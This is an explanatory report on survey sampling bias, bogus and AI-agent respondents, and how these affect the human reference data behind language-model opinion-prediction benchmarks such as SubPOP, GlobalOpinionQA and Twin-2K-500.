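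The type of panel is only a rough guide to how accurate a survey will be. In 2016, Pew Research Center's *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* showed that accuracy varied substantially among nine opt-in samples from eight vendors. Rohr and colleagues found remarkable differences among surveys even though three of them drew on the same online panel.

### Where the error comes from

Pew's samples had about 5,000 people each. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the error, which shows when a sample of 50,000 would have been more accurate and when it would not.

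Suppose a population has N people and n of them respond. For each person, let R be 1 if the person responds and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the person holds a certain opinion and 0 if not. The sampled fraction f is n/N, which is also the average of R over the population.

The survey's estimate is the number of respondents who hold the opinion divided by the number of respondents. If we divide both numbers by N, the estimate becomes the average of R × Y divided by f. The true share is the average of Y. The error is the difference between them:

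error = average(R × Y) / f − average(Y) = [average(R × Y) − f × average(Y)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. A correlation, ρ, is a covariance divided by the standard deviations of both quantities, so the covariance equals ρ × σ_R × σ. Here σ is the standard deviation of Y, which measures how much people differ on the question. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation σ_R is √(f(1 − f)). Putting this into the formula gives

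error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The first factor, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between responding and holding the opinion. The second depends only on the share of the population that responded. The third is largest, at 0.5, when the population is evenly split. Meng's result needs no assumptions about how people entered the sample, because it only rearranges the definition of the error. It does assume that people's recorded answers are their true ones.

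We can check this against the earlier example of 1,000 adults and their understanding of company data. In that example, 30% of the population would say "Nothing", but only 6 of the 34 respondents (17.6%) do. The covariance is 0.006 − 0.034 × 0.30 = −0.0042. Dividing it by f (0.034) gives an error of −0.124, or about 12 points too low. Multiplying the correlation (−0.051), the second factor (5.33) and σ (0.458) also gives −0.124.

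A correlation of −0.051 looks weak but produces a large error. In a national survey, even a far smaller correlation does serious harm. Take a population of 258 million, about the number of US adults, an evenly split question, 2,000 respondents and a ρ of 0.0003:

error = 0.0003 × √(257,998,000 / 2,000) × 0.5 = 0.0003 × 359 × 0.5 ≈ 0.054

The survey finds 55.4% instead of 50%. Its usual margin of error, which allows only for chance, is plus or minus 2.2 points.

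A ρ of 0.0003 means that people who hold the opinion are 24% more likely to respond than people who do not, a difference that could easily arise in practice. About 8.6 in every million people who hold it respond, compared with 6.9 in every million who do not. The correlation is small because almost nobody in the country is in the sample, so R is 0 for nearly everyone and cannot correlate strongly with anything. Even if all 2,000 respondents held the opinion, ρ would be only 0.0028.

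Another way to express the damage is the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be expected to have an error as large as this one:

n_eff = n / (N − n) × 1/ρ²

In the example, the effective sample size is about 86, so the 2,000 respondents give an estimate as accurate as one from 86 randomly chosen people who all answer. The effective sample size is roughly σ² divided by the square of the error, so it adds no information about the survey once the error is known.

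Researchers cannot calculate ρ from a survey alone, because the survey has no answers from the people who did not respond. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), which applies Meng's formula to a global health survey, makes the same point. To solve for ρ, researchers need the true population figure so they can calculate the survey's error. For most of the opinions in a benchmark, ρ remains unknown.

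### Why more respondents do not help

If chance alone decides who is in the sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N in size, or 0.00006 for US adults, and is as likely to be positive as negative. The error then shrinks as n grows, as textbooks describe.

When people decide for themselves whether to respond, a larger sample may come from inviting more people while each kind of person remains as willing as before. Suppose a share p of the population holds an opinion, and those people are k times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their expected share among the respondents is

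kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The formula does not include the sample size n, so with p = 0.5 and k = 1.24, the result is about 55.4% whether 2,000 or 2 million people respond.

Meng's formula is consistent with this because ρ rises as n grows, which cancels the fall in the second factor. Solving the formula for ρ gives ρ = (error / σ) × √(n / (N − n)). If the error stays the same, ρ grows roughly with the square root of the sampled fraction. The table continues the national example.

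| Respondents | √((N − n)/n) | ρ | Error in points | Usual margin of error in points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 359 | 0.0003 | 5.4 | ±2.2 | 86 |
| 20,000 | 114 | 0.0009 | 5.4 | ±0.7 | 86 |
| 200,000 | 36 | 0.0030 | 5.4 | ±0.2 | 86 |
| 2,000,000 | 11 | 0.0095 | 5.4 | ±0.07 | 86 |

As a biased panel grows, the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number, which makes that number look more trustworthy. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

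If ρ had stayed at 0.0003, a sample of 200,000 would have had an error of half a point. But ρ would have stayed that low only if the 24% gap in willingness to respond had shrunk to about 2% as the survey grew. Sending the same invitation to more people would not narrow the gap, though extra money or reminders might, by persuading reluctant people.

*unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a sample of 99% of the population would be almost exactly right even with some bias, because hardly anyone would be missing. No opinion survey comes close to that share, and all the respondents in the last row of the table together make up less than 1% of US adults.

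Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large academic survey, he estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for people's stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. With that ρ, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

The 2024 Cooperative Election Study had the same problem. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined its 60,000 respondents. The survey company YouGov had picked them from its pool to resemble a sample of US adults on traits such as gender and race. Before weighting, the sample still understated Trump's vote. Among people whose vote was on record, ρ averaged −0.003 across the states.

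That study had 4,222 respondents in Texas and 88 in Wyoming. But Chooi estimates that the effective sample size for Trump's vote share was 19 in Texas and 17 in Wyoming, and between 12 and 22 in every state. These figures use all respondents, including people who did not vote. Chooi attributes the pattern to ρ being about the same in every state. Because the survey reached a similar fraction of each state's population, the same pattern would appear if Trump voters were less likely to respond by the same proportion everywhere.

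A large number of respondents is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark's reference distribution is accurate. A larger sample makes the estimated share of people giving each answer more stable, which is useful for small groups. But if the sample is biased, those shares will converge on the answers of the kind of people who respond.

### Two very large surveys of vaccination

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign gave researchers an unusually good chance to see this happen, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept an official count of first doses and several surveys asked people whether they had had one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with that count.

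| Survey | Typical number of respondents | Whom the organisers invited | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Random sample of active Facebook users | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Random sample of homes with an email address or mobile number on file | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Members of a probability-based panel that recruits by post | About 4 points |

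The smallest survey did best. Its 95% confidence interval, the range that allows for chance, contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the intervals of the two large surveys almost always missed it. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

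That number follows directly from the size of the error, because a random sample of about nine people would typically be off by 17 points when opinion is evenly split. The number applies only to one national percentage and does not mean that the rest of the data were worthless.

Neither of the large surveys in this study used an opt-in panel, although Langer includes the study in his case against opt-in samples. Both surveys began with random selection from a list that left people out. The Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number for about 81% of the households on its list, and most of the people invited to either survey did not respond. The study is therefore better evidence about incomplete lists and low response than about panels that people choose to join.

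Part of the Facebook survey's error came from education. The organisers had not weighted by education or race, and the share of people without a four-year degree in the weighted sample was nearly 20 percentage points too low. These people were less likely to be vaccinated. Based on the Household Pulse's vaccination rates at each level of education, their underrepresentation accounts for roughly 3 of the 11 points by which the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination in late March.

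The Household Pulse did weight by both, and its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to approximate the Facebook survey's weights. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. So most of the difference between the Axios-Ipsos and Facebook estimates must come from something other than these weights.

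One possibility is that Axios-Ipsos reached people the others missed, including some without internet access, to whom Ipsos gave tablets. But the wave that Bradley and colleagues examined included only 21 such people, and leaving them out raised the estimate by just half a percentage point. The large surveys may also have had too few rural people or Republicans, but neither survey asked about party, so nobody could check the share of Republicans.

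Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure. Axios-Ipsos did well because of how it recruited its respondents, not because it was small.

### The reply from the Facebook survey's researchers

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University, responded to an earlier draft of the paper. In *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), they agree that their survey overstated vaccination and that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy, but they object to using ρ as a general measure of a survey's quality.

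Their first objection is that they built the survey for a different purpose, to detect sudden local rises in COVID-19 symptoms, which requires many respondents in many places every day. A steady bias does little harm to such a survey, because a jump in the numbers is still visible. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone ill nearby followed official case counts closely across the states.

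The survey was also useful for ranking states by vaccination rate, which could help a government decide where to send resources. Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated random samples and found that ranking the states equally well would take nearly 4,000 people for 27 March and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. The draft they were responding to had put the survey's effective sample size at 20, and a random sample of 20 people could not include someone from every state.

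Bradley and colleagues pointed out that the survey's ranking of states agreed poorly with the official ranking in March, scoring 0.31 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Reinhart and Tibshirani answer that the states' true rates were still close together then, so even a good survey would have had difficulty ranking them. Bradley and colleagues' own figure for May, when the rates differed more, is 0.78.

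A second objection is that a rising ρ doesn't necessarily mean the sample is getting worse. The Facebook survey's ρ rose during the spring, but Reinhart and Tibshirani show with a simple model that this can happen even if nobody's chance of responding changes. In the model, half the population is sceptical of vaccines. Sceptics are half as likely as the others to be vaccinated at any given time, and a quarter as likely to respond.

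Suppose that early on, 20% of the willing half and 10% of the sceptics have had a dose. The true rate is 15%, but the survey's estimate is 18% because four-fifths of its respondents come from the willing half. Later, when the rates are 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey's estimate is 72%. The error has grown from 3 points to 12. With a daily sample of 30,000 from 250 million adults, ρ has grown from about 0.0009 to about 0.0027.

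Bradley and colleagues accept this in the October 2021 version of their paper. Because of this, one should not use ρ to compare the quality of two surveys with different questions, dates or sample sizes. Relying on trends also has limits. In the model, the survey correctly finds that vaccination is rising, but it puts the rise at 54 points when the true rise is 45.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's most serious objection is that the calculated ρ mixes selection bias with misreporting. Meng's formula assumes that recorded answers are true, but researchers calculate ρ from the total error, which also includes false or mistaken answers. They give two extreme examples. In the first, an interviewer intimidates everyone in a perfectly random sample into claiming to be vaccinated, when only half are. The calculated ρ is large even though there is no selection bias. In the second, only vaccinated people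 respond, but half misread the question and say they are unvaccinated. The survey finds 50%, which is the true rate, so the calculated ρ is zero despite extreme selection.

The three surveys did not ask the same question, which could have affected the comparison between them. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had had a vaccine. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they personally knew anyone who had, and "Yes, I have received the vaccine" was one of the answers. Someone embarrassed to be unvaccinated could still say yes by choosing a relative or a friend. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that this may have led to fewer false claims of vaccination in the Axios-Ipsos survey.

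The large surveys were badly wrong about the national vaccination rate, whatever their wording or purpose. There is also strong evidence that selection was at least partly to blame, since the Facebook survey plainly had too few people without a degree. But Bradley and colleagues cannot say how much of the 17-point error came from selection, and by calling ρ "data quality" they imply a broader judgment of the survey than one percentage can support.

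An opinion-prediction benchmark usually uses a survey's percentages as exact targets. The Facebook survey failed at this use, and Reinhart and Tibshirani do not defend it. Their defence would apply better to a benchmark that tested whether a model could rank states by support for a policy, or predict whether support had risen or fallen. Even then, the bias would have to be similar in every state for the ranking to be reliable, and change only slowly for the trend to be.

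False answers distort a benchmark's reference distribution, just as missing people do. Better recruitment can bring in missing people, but it cannot correct a question that makes people hide what they think. To find out how much each problem contributed to the vaccination errors, researchers would have had to ask the same population both versions of the question, and Reinhart and Tibshirani knew of no survey that had done so.

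## What do insincere and automated respondents do to the data?

An online survey may record answers as coming from a 24-year-old Hispanic woman when they came from a computer program or a 50-year-old man who wanted the dollar reward. Survey researchers use the term "bogus respondents" for people who make no effort to answer truthfully and only want to collect the reward. Weighting can often reduce selection bias, but it cannot correct a record of a person who doesn't exist. If the sample has too few young Hispanic women and the pollster counts each of them twice, the false record also counts twice.

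Bogus answers also damage tests of how well a model predicts an individual's answers, which selection bias leaves mostly unharmed. If a respondent made up both their answers and their personal details, a wrong prediction is no evidence against the model.

### Why opt-in panels attract fraud

Opt-in panels usually pay by the survey and let anyone sign up, so one person can open several accounts. Courtney Kennedy of Pew gave Gramlich a hypothetical example in which five automated accounts each complete 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey. They would earn $30,000 a month if the panel company never noticed. A member of Pew's own panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives $11 for each on average, so cheating would bring in $22 a month at most.

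Fraudsters can't add themselves to a probability-based panel, because the organisers choose the addresses. A member can still lie or ask a chatbot for the answers, but nobody can do so on a large scale. The difference shows up in Pew's comparison of six samples, where 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon things, compared with only 1 to 2% in the probability-based panels.

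### Pew's test of three screening methods

Pollsters try to find and remove bogus respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways of doing this on 11,114 US adults from an opt-in marketplace who took the survey in the two weeks after the November 2024 presidential election.

One method was to ask trap questions, to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Pew asked respondents whether they used Fizzypress, a social media platform it had made up, and whether they had received payments from a railroad agency that closed in 1920. It also asked whether they had visited the International Space Station or served on a rare type of icebreaker. Between 6% and 10% said yes to each question, and 18% said yes to at least one.

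Another method was a commercial prescreening service, which asks a few short questions before the survey and checks the respondent's device and location. The service normally turns away anyone who fails, but Pew let them continue so that it could see how they answered. They made up 48% of the sample.

The last method was to look respondents up in a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered US voters. Only 49% agreed to give their name and address, and Pew found 73% of those in the file. Keeping only the matches removed 64% of the sample.

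| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a poor answer to an open-ended question | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average gain for an answer shown first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

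The open-ended question asked what politicians should know about the respondent's own situation. Poor answers included gibberish, praise such as "Good service", unrelated remarks, and text that a language model had probably written.

The fourth row shows how much the order of the options affects the results. Pew asked whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay in the country legally and showed the two answers in random order. When "should not be allowed" came first, 43% chose it, compared with 34% when it came second. Attentive people would have given nearly the same result in either order.

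Trap questions and prescreening improved the data by similar amounts, although prescreening removed more than twice as many people. Prescreening probably discarded many honest respondents, but Mercer had no direct way to count them. Trap questions have an advantage on the yes-saying measure because they screen people out for saying yes.

Voter-file matching made the data worse because it excluded people who declined to give their details, most of whom were honest. Only 3% of those who declined said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a voter record, possibly someone else's.

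Strict identity checks meant to remove fraud can therefore create selection bias. In a survey about what companies do with personal data, for example, they would exclude many of the people most worried about it. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, raise the same concern about biometric checks, which undocumented workers and political minorities may have good reason to refuse.

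### When two errors cancel out

All three screening methods made the election estimate less accurate. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, which was right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. After screening, Harris led by 3 to 7 points, although she had lost the election.

Mercer's explanation is that the honest respondents included too many Harris supporters, and that bogus respondents had hidden this by saying they had voted for Trump. Those who said yes to 10 or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points. This probably didn't reflect a preference for Republicans, because similar respondents in Pew's earlier comparison favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points when asked about the 2020 election. Mercer thinks it plausible that many of them say they voted for whoever won.

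The unscreened estimate was nearly right because selection bias and false answers pulled it in opposite directions. A researcher who judged the data by the election result alone would have kept the bogus respondents and had worse data on most other questions.

### False members of small groups

The trap questions flagged self-identified Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents, and prescreening flagged them 19 points more often. Both methods were also especially likely to flag people who said they were under 30. Mercer's explanation is that bogus respondents tend to claim they belong to these groups, not that young or Hispanic people are careless. They may do this because researchers are eager to recruit these groups, so the claim gets a person into more surveys. Surveys also often ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes/no question, so someone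 who says yes to everything is recorded as Hispanic.

False claims like these do the most damage to the answer shares for small groups. If b is the fraction of a group's records that are bogus, then

error = b × (share of bogus respondents who give an answer − share of genuine respondents who give it)

Suppose 250 of a survey's 5,000 respondents are bogus, and half of these claim to be Hispanic. The survey also has 700 genuine Hispanic respondents, so bogus respondents make up 15% of the Hispanic group but only 3% of everyone else. In both groups, 10% of genuine respondents would say yes to a question.

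| Share who say yes | Everyone | Hispanic group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine respondents only | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Bogus respondents answer at random | 12.0% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Bogus respondents always say yes | 14.5% | 23.6% | 12.7% |

If the bogus respondents answer at random, the overall figure is off by 2 points and the Hispanic figure by 6. The survey also shows a gap of about 5 points between the groups when there is none, and the gap grows to 11 points if the bogus respondents always say yes. A benchmark that used these shares would penalise a model for correctly predicting that the groups agree.

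If bogus respondents were equally common in both groups and answered the same way in each, they would make real differences between the groups look smaller. With 15% of the records bogus in each group, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 17.

Random answers to a yes/no question distort the result most when nearly all genuine respondents give the same answer, and not at all when genuine respondents are evenly split, because random answers are evenly split too. This helps explain why opt-in polls can be accurate on presidential approval and badly wrong about rare behaviour.

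### How many answers come from language models?

Language models have made it easier to give false answers that look sensible. In Pew's November 2024 survey, only about 1% of the open-ended answers were recognisably written by a model, though Mercer notes that less obvious cases may have gone unnoticed.

Estimates of how common machine-written answers are depend on what researchers count. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, programs that complete a survey once a person gives them the link, and programs that run panel accounts with no human involved. This distinction matters for opinion-prediction benchmarks, which mostly use multiple-choice questions. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a comment may still choose their own answers to those questions, while a program that completes the whole survey supplies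 every answer.

Getting help from chatbots is fairly common among respondents. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) found that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 had submitted text consistent with help from AI or from someone else. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though each group had only about 50 people. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of around 800 Prolific users in which about a third said they had used a language model for open-ended answers, but fewer than 10% did so very often.

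The best evidence on programs that take whole surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail them, and 2.4% failed. They then gave the tests to 893 respondents on seven platforms. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 9% to 20% on five others, and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026.

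Some of the respondents who failed were people, not programs. People at home may look up answers or paste in text, which the volunteers tested in person could not easily do. The 6% failure rate on Prolific was also not clearly different from the volunteers' rate, because each platform had only 76 to 205 respondents.

Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues found much lower rates in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). Among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, they detected automated programs in 11 to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less everywhere else. Most of the programs looked like scripted bots rather than language models. Differences in how carefully humans answered were a much bigger problem.

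Prolific funded that study and sells access to respondents, so it benefits from a low figure. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outside researchers cannot check the result because Prolific has not given them its detection tool. CloudResearch, which also sells samples, reports in Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* that fully autonomous programs make up less than 0.1% of its traffic.

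The studies can be reconciled because Gordon and colleagues searched for automated programs, while the tests used by Zhang and colleagues could also detect people who pasted in answers. Fully automated respondents were therefore probably rare outside Mechanical Turk, although partly machine-written responses were not.

### What automated respondents can do

Westwood showed in 2025 that a language model could take surveys convincingly. His program passed 99.8% of standard quality checks and gave answers that fitted its persona, according to NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026). Sensible answers are therefore no longer good evidence that a respondent is human.

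Rothschild and colleagues reply that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a panel for months while the company watches for odd behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Automated respondents can also cost more to run than they earn. Zhang and colleagues commissioned one whose designer knew all their tests in advance. The tests never caught it, but it cost $6.23 to run for each survey, and the survey paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby find this only mildly reassuring, since such programs have quickly been getting cheaper.

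Zhang and colleagues also showed that suspect responses can change a result. They asked respondents to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing the suspect responses from the Mechanical Turk sample lowered its average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person volunteers' rating.

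This question was unusually likely to show an effect, because people who use AI to complete surveys may sincerely think it acceptable. The shift could be smaller on questions about taxes or immigration. Still, Rilla, Werner and colleagues note in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) that models' answers tend to vary less than people's, so AI-written responses could make the public look more uniform than it is.

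### When models help write the answer key

Machine-written answers are an extra problem for opinion-prediction benchmarks, because the reference distribution is supposed to represent human opinion. If models wrote some of the answers in it, another model can score well by agreeing with them.

Suppose a model's predicted answer shares have a total variation distance of 0.20 from the shares among real people. If 10% of the survey's answers came from programs that answer just as the model predicts, its measured distance would fall to 0.18, making it look more accurate than it is. A model that predicted the real people's shares perfectly would have a measured distance of 0.02 instead of 0.

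No published study appears to have measured this effect on an opinion-prediction benchmark. The closest evidence comes from a text-labeling task. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked paid workers to mark which themes came up in 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a model and could accept or reject them.

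The researchers then treated the workers' majority labels as correct and scored the models against them using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels and is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, but 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen Llama's suggestions.

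If respondents use a language model to answer, the benchmark could favour language models in general, not only the one they used. Llama, for example, scored 0.62 when GPT-4's own labels served as the answer key, but 0.44 against the labels of people working alone.

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to opinion surveys. Every worker in the assisted groups saw the model's suggestions, whereas only a minority of respondents on most panels seem to use a model. The workers were also choosing themes for someone else's words, and people may be less willing to accept suggestions about their own opinions.

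The risk of machine-written answers is greatest in recent data from opt-in sources. The polls behind OpinionQA ended in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and came from a probability-based panel, so machine-written answers are very unlikely to have affected them. Newer multiple-choice data are harder to check afterwards because, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, most detectors look for patterns in written text. They propose checking whether respondents' answers agree with one another in ways that a model's answers cannot explain. This works best against people who copy a model or answer at random, and less well against more elaborate cheating.

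Researchers who notice machine-written answers do not always remove them. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from paid online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed answers written by a model, 25 excluded them and six kept them without special treatment.

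## Which human samples stand behind the main benchmarks?

How much these problems affect a benchmark depends on whose answers it uses. Most benchmarks reuse surveys that other organisations ran for their own purposes. Some rely on paid online workers, and at least one counts votes on social media.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced SubPOP, which draws mainly on Pew's American Trends Panel, also the source for OpinionQA. All 3,229 of SubPOP's training questions come from that panel. Another 133 questions, kept for testing, come from the 2022 General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey that selects households at random. For other countries, the usual sources are the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. Durmus and colleagues (2023) used both to build GlobalOpinionQA. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen,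 Zhu and Zheng, 2026) combined the GSS with the World Values Survey to test whether models fail in the same ways in the US and abroad.

Digital twins need many answers from the same person, which few public surveys offer. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore paid people on Prolific to answer 500 questions each for *Twin-2K-500*. The people who rated chatbots' replies for PRISM, a 2024 dataset, were also recruited on Prolific. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) compared models with workers on Mechanical Turk.

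*MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2025) uses polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces JEVal, a broad test of decision-making that reuses questions from GlobalOpinionQA and PRISM.

| Benchmark | Who answered | How they came to answer | Mode | Whom the answers are meant to describe | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubPOP, training | Members of the American Trends Panel | Random selection | Online | US adults in 22 groups | Supplied; the account of the dataset does not mention using them |
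| SubPOP, testing | GSS respondents, 2022 | Random selection | In person, online and by phone | US adults in 22 groups | Supplied; the account of the dataset does not mention using them |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Respondents to the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys | Mostly random selection | Mostly in person or by phone | Adults in each country | Supplied; use not confirmed |
| Chen and colleagues | GSS respondents, 2016–2024, and World Values Survey respondents in 63 countries | Mostly random selection | Mixed | US adults, and adults in each country | Supplied; deliberately not used |
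| Twin-2K-500 | 2,058 Prolific members | Signed up for the site; sampled by age, sex and ethnicity | Online | The US population | None described |
| PRISM | Prolific members in many countries | Signed up for the site | Online | People who might use chatbots | Use not confirmed |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2,046 Mechanical Turk workers | Signed up for the site | Online | People in general | None; the majority of raters decides |
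| MindVote | Voters in Reddit and Weibo polls | Saw a poll and chose to vote | Online | Public opinion, as people express it on social media | None; the data include no voter traits |
| JEVal | The people behind 200 GlobalOpinionQA and 400 PRISM questions | As in those datasets | As in those datasets | Countries, and individual PRISM participants | As in those datasets |

Where the table says "not confirmed", users should check the benchmark's paper and code before they assume that its shares are weighted.

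### Weights supplied and weights used

Suh and colleagues want to train models on polls partly because pollsters calibrate their results to the population, whereas some groups write far more of the web's text than others. But their account of how they built SubPOP does not mention applying Pew's survey weights. Anyone could check whether they did by calculating the answer shares from Pew's public files, with and without weights, and comparing both with SubPOP's.

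Weights affect the results for a single group as well as those for the whole population. If too many of the women on a panel have degrees, for example, the unweighted results for women will lean towards the opinions of those with degrees.

Some of SubPOP's groups are also very small. In one of Pew's polls, Muslims made up 0.7% of respondents and atheists 0.6%. A poll of 5,000 people with the same mix would include about 35 Muslims, so the percentage of them choosing any given answer would have a margin of sampling error of up to 17 points.

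Suh and colleagues account for chance by repeatedly drawing random sets of respondents from the survey and measuring how far each set's answers are from those of the full sample. The average distance is a practical limit on how well any model could do. But these sets contain only people who responded, so the limit doesn't account for selection bias.

A model trained on SubPOP's Pew questions and tested on OpinionQA is trained and tested on answers from the same panel, so it could score well partly by learning that panel's peculiarities. The GSS questions are a useful check because a different organisation recruited those respondents. Compared with the best alternative methods, training on SubPOP reduced the distance from the human answers by 32 to 46% on OpinionQA and by 39 to 42% on the GSS. The gains were similar, so peculiarities of Pew's panel probably explain little of the improvement,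 although both surveys may miss some of the same people.

Chen and colleagues tested whether leaving out the official weights mattered by calculating the human answer shares with and without them. They compared the two sets of shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The average divergence was 0.0001 and the largest was 0.0003, so they kept the simpler unweighted shares.

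These figures make the effect of weighting look smaller than it is, because divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the difference. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, a divergence of 0.0003 means a shift of about 2 percentage points, and 0.0001 means just over 1 point. For comparison, Pew's three probability-based panels were off by 2.6 points on average. The missing weights still cannot explain the models' errors, because even the closest model diverged from the overall human shares by 0.011, or about 12 points on the same kind of question.

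The weighted and unweighted answers nearly agree in the test, but both could still differ from the public's answers because the weights adjust for only certain traits.

Chen and colleagues also removed everyone with a missing value for any trait used in the prompts, which for the GSS included political views and party. People who care little about politics may be more likely to skip such questions, so the remaining sample could be more interested in politics than the original. The World Values Survey data include 91,774 people from 63 countries, or about 1,460 per country. When the researchers pool these answers without weights, a small country can count as much as a large one, so the pooled shares describe the respondents rather than the combined population of the 63 countries.

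### What "representative" means on a paid platform

Toubia and colleagues call their 2,058 respondents a representative US sample. In January 2025 they set out to recruit 2,500 Prolific members, sampled by age, sex and ethnicity. A sample can match the population on these traits and still include too many graduates, Democrats or people who enjoy questionnaires.

The sampling also applied only to the people who started the study. Of the 2,509 who completed the first round, 2,058 (82%) completed all four. They spent an average of nearly two and a half hours on the questions and earned $37. That is a low dropout rate for such a long study, but those who left may have been busier or less patient than those who stayed.

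Toubia and colleagues give two main reasons to trust the data. Their respondents reproduced nearly all the well-known results on errors of judgment that the study tested. When respondents answered the same questions again, their answers agreed with their earlier ones at a rate of 81.7%, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. These results suggest that respondents paid attention, but they don't show that respondents resemble the public, since an attentive sample of graduates could have done just as well.

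The sample's limits hardly matter for the dataset's main purpose, which is to predict each person's own answers. The researchers also test whether twins reproduce average differences between randomly assigned groups, such as people who read different versions of the same problem. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for these respondents, but the difference could be larger or smaller in the general public. The limits would matter most to someone who used the sample's overall answer shares to measure national opinion.

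Other researchers have reused these respondents several times. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) invited them back for further studies between April and June 2025. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) used their answers to test a method for surveys that combine human answers with model predictions. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) used their digital twins to replicate 19 experiments. If these 2,058 people are unusual in some way, the studies could agree only because they share respondents.

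The interview study of 1,052 participants by Park and colleagues is a separate source of twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes that sample as representative too. It also notes that both projects had to collect data specially, and that nobody had published twins built from the mixed records companies already hold, such as repeat surveys and loyalty programmes. Such twins would be cheaper, but they would represent a company's customers or panel members.

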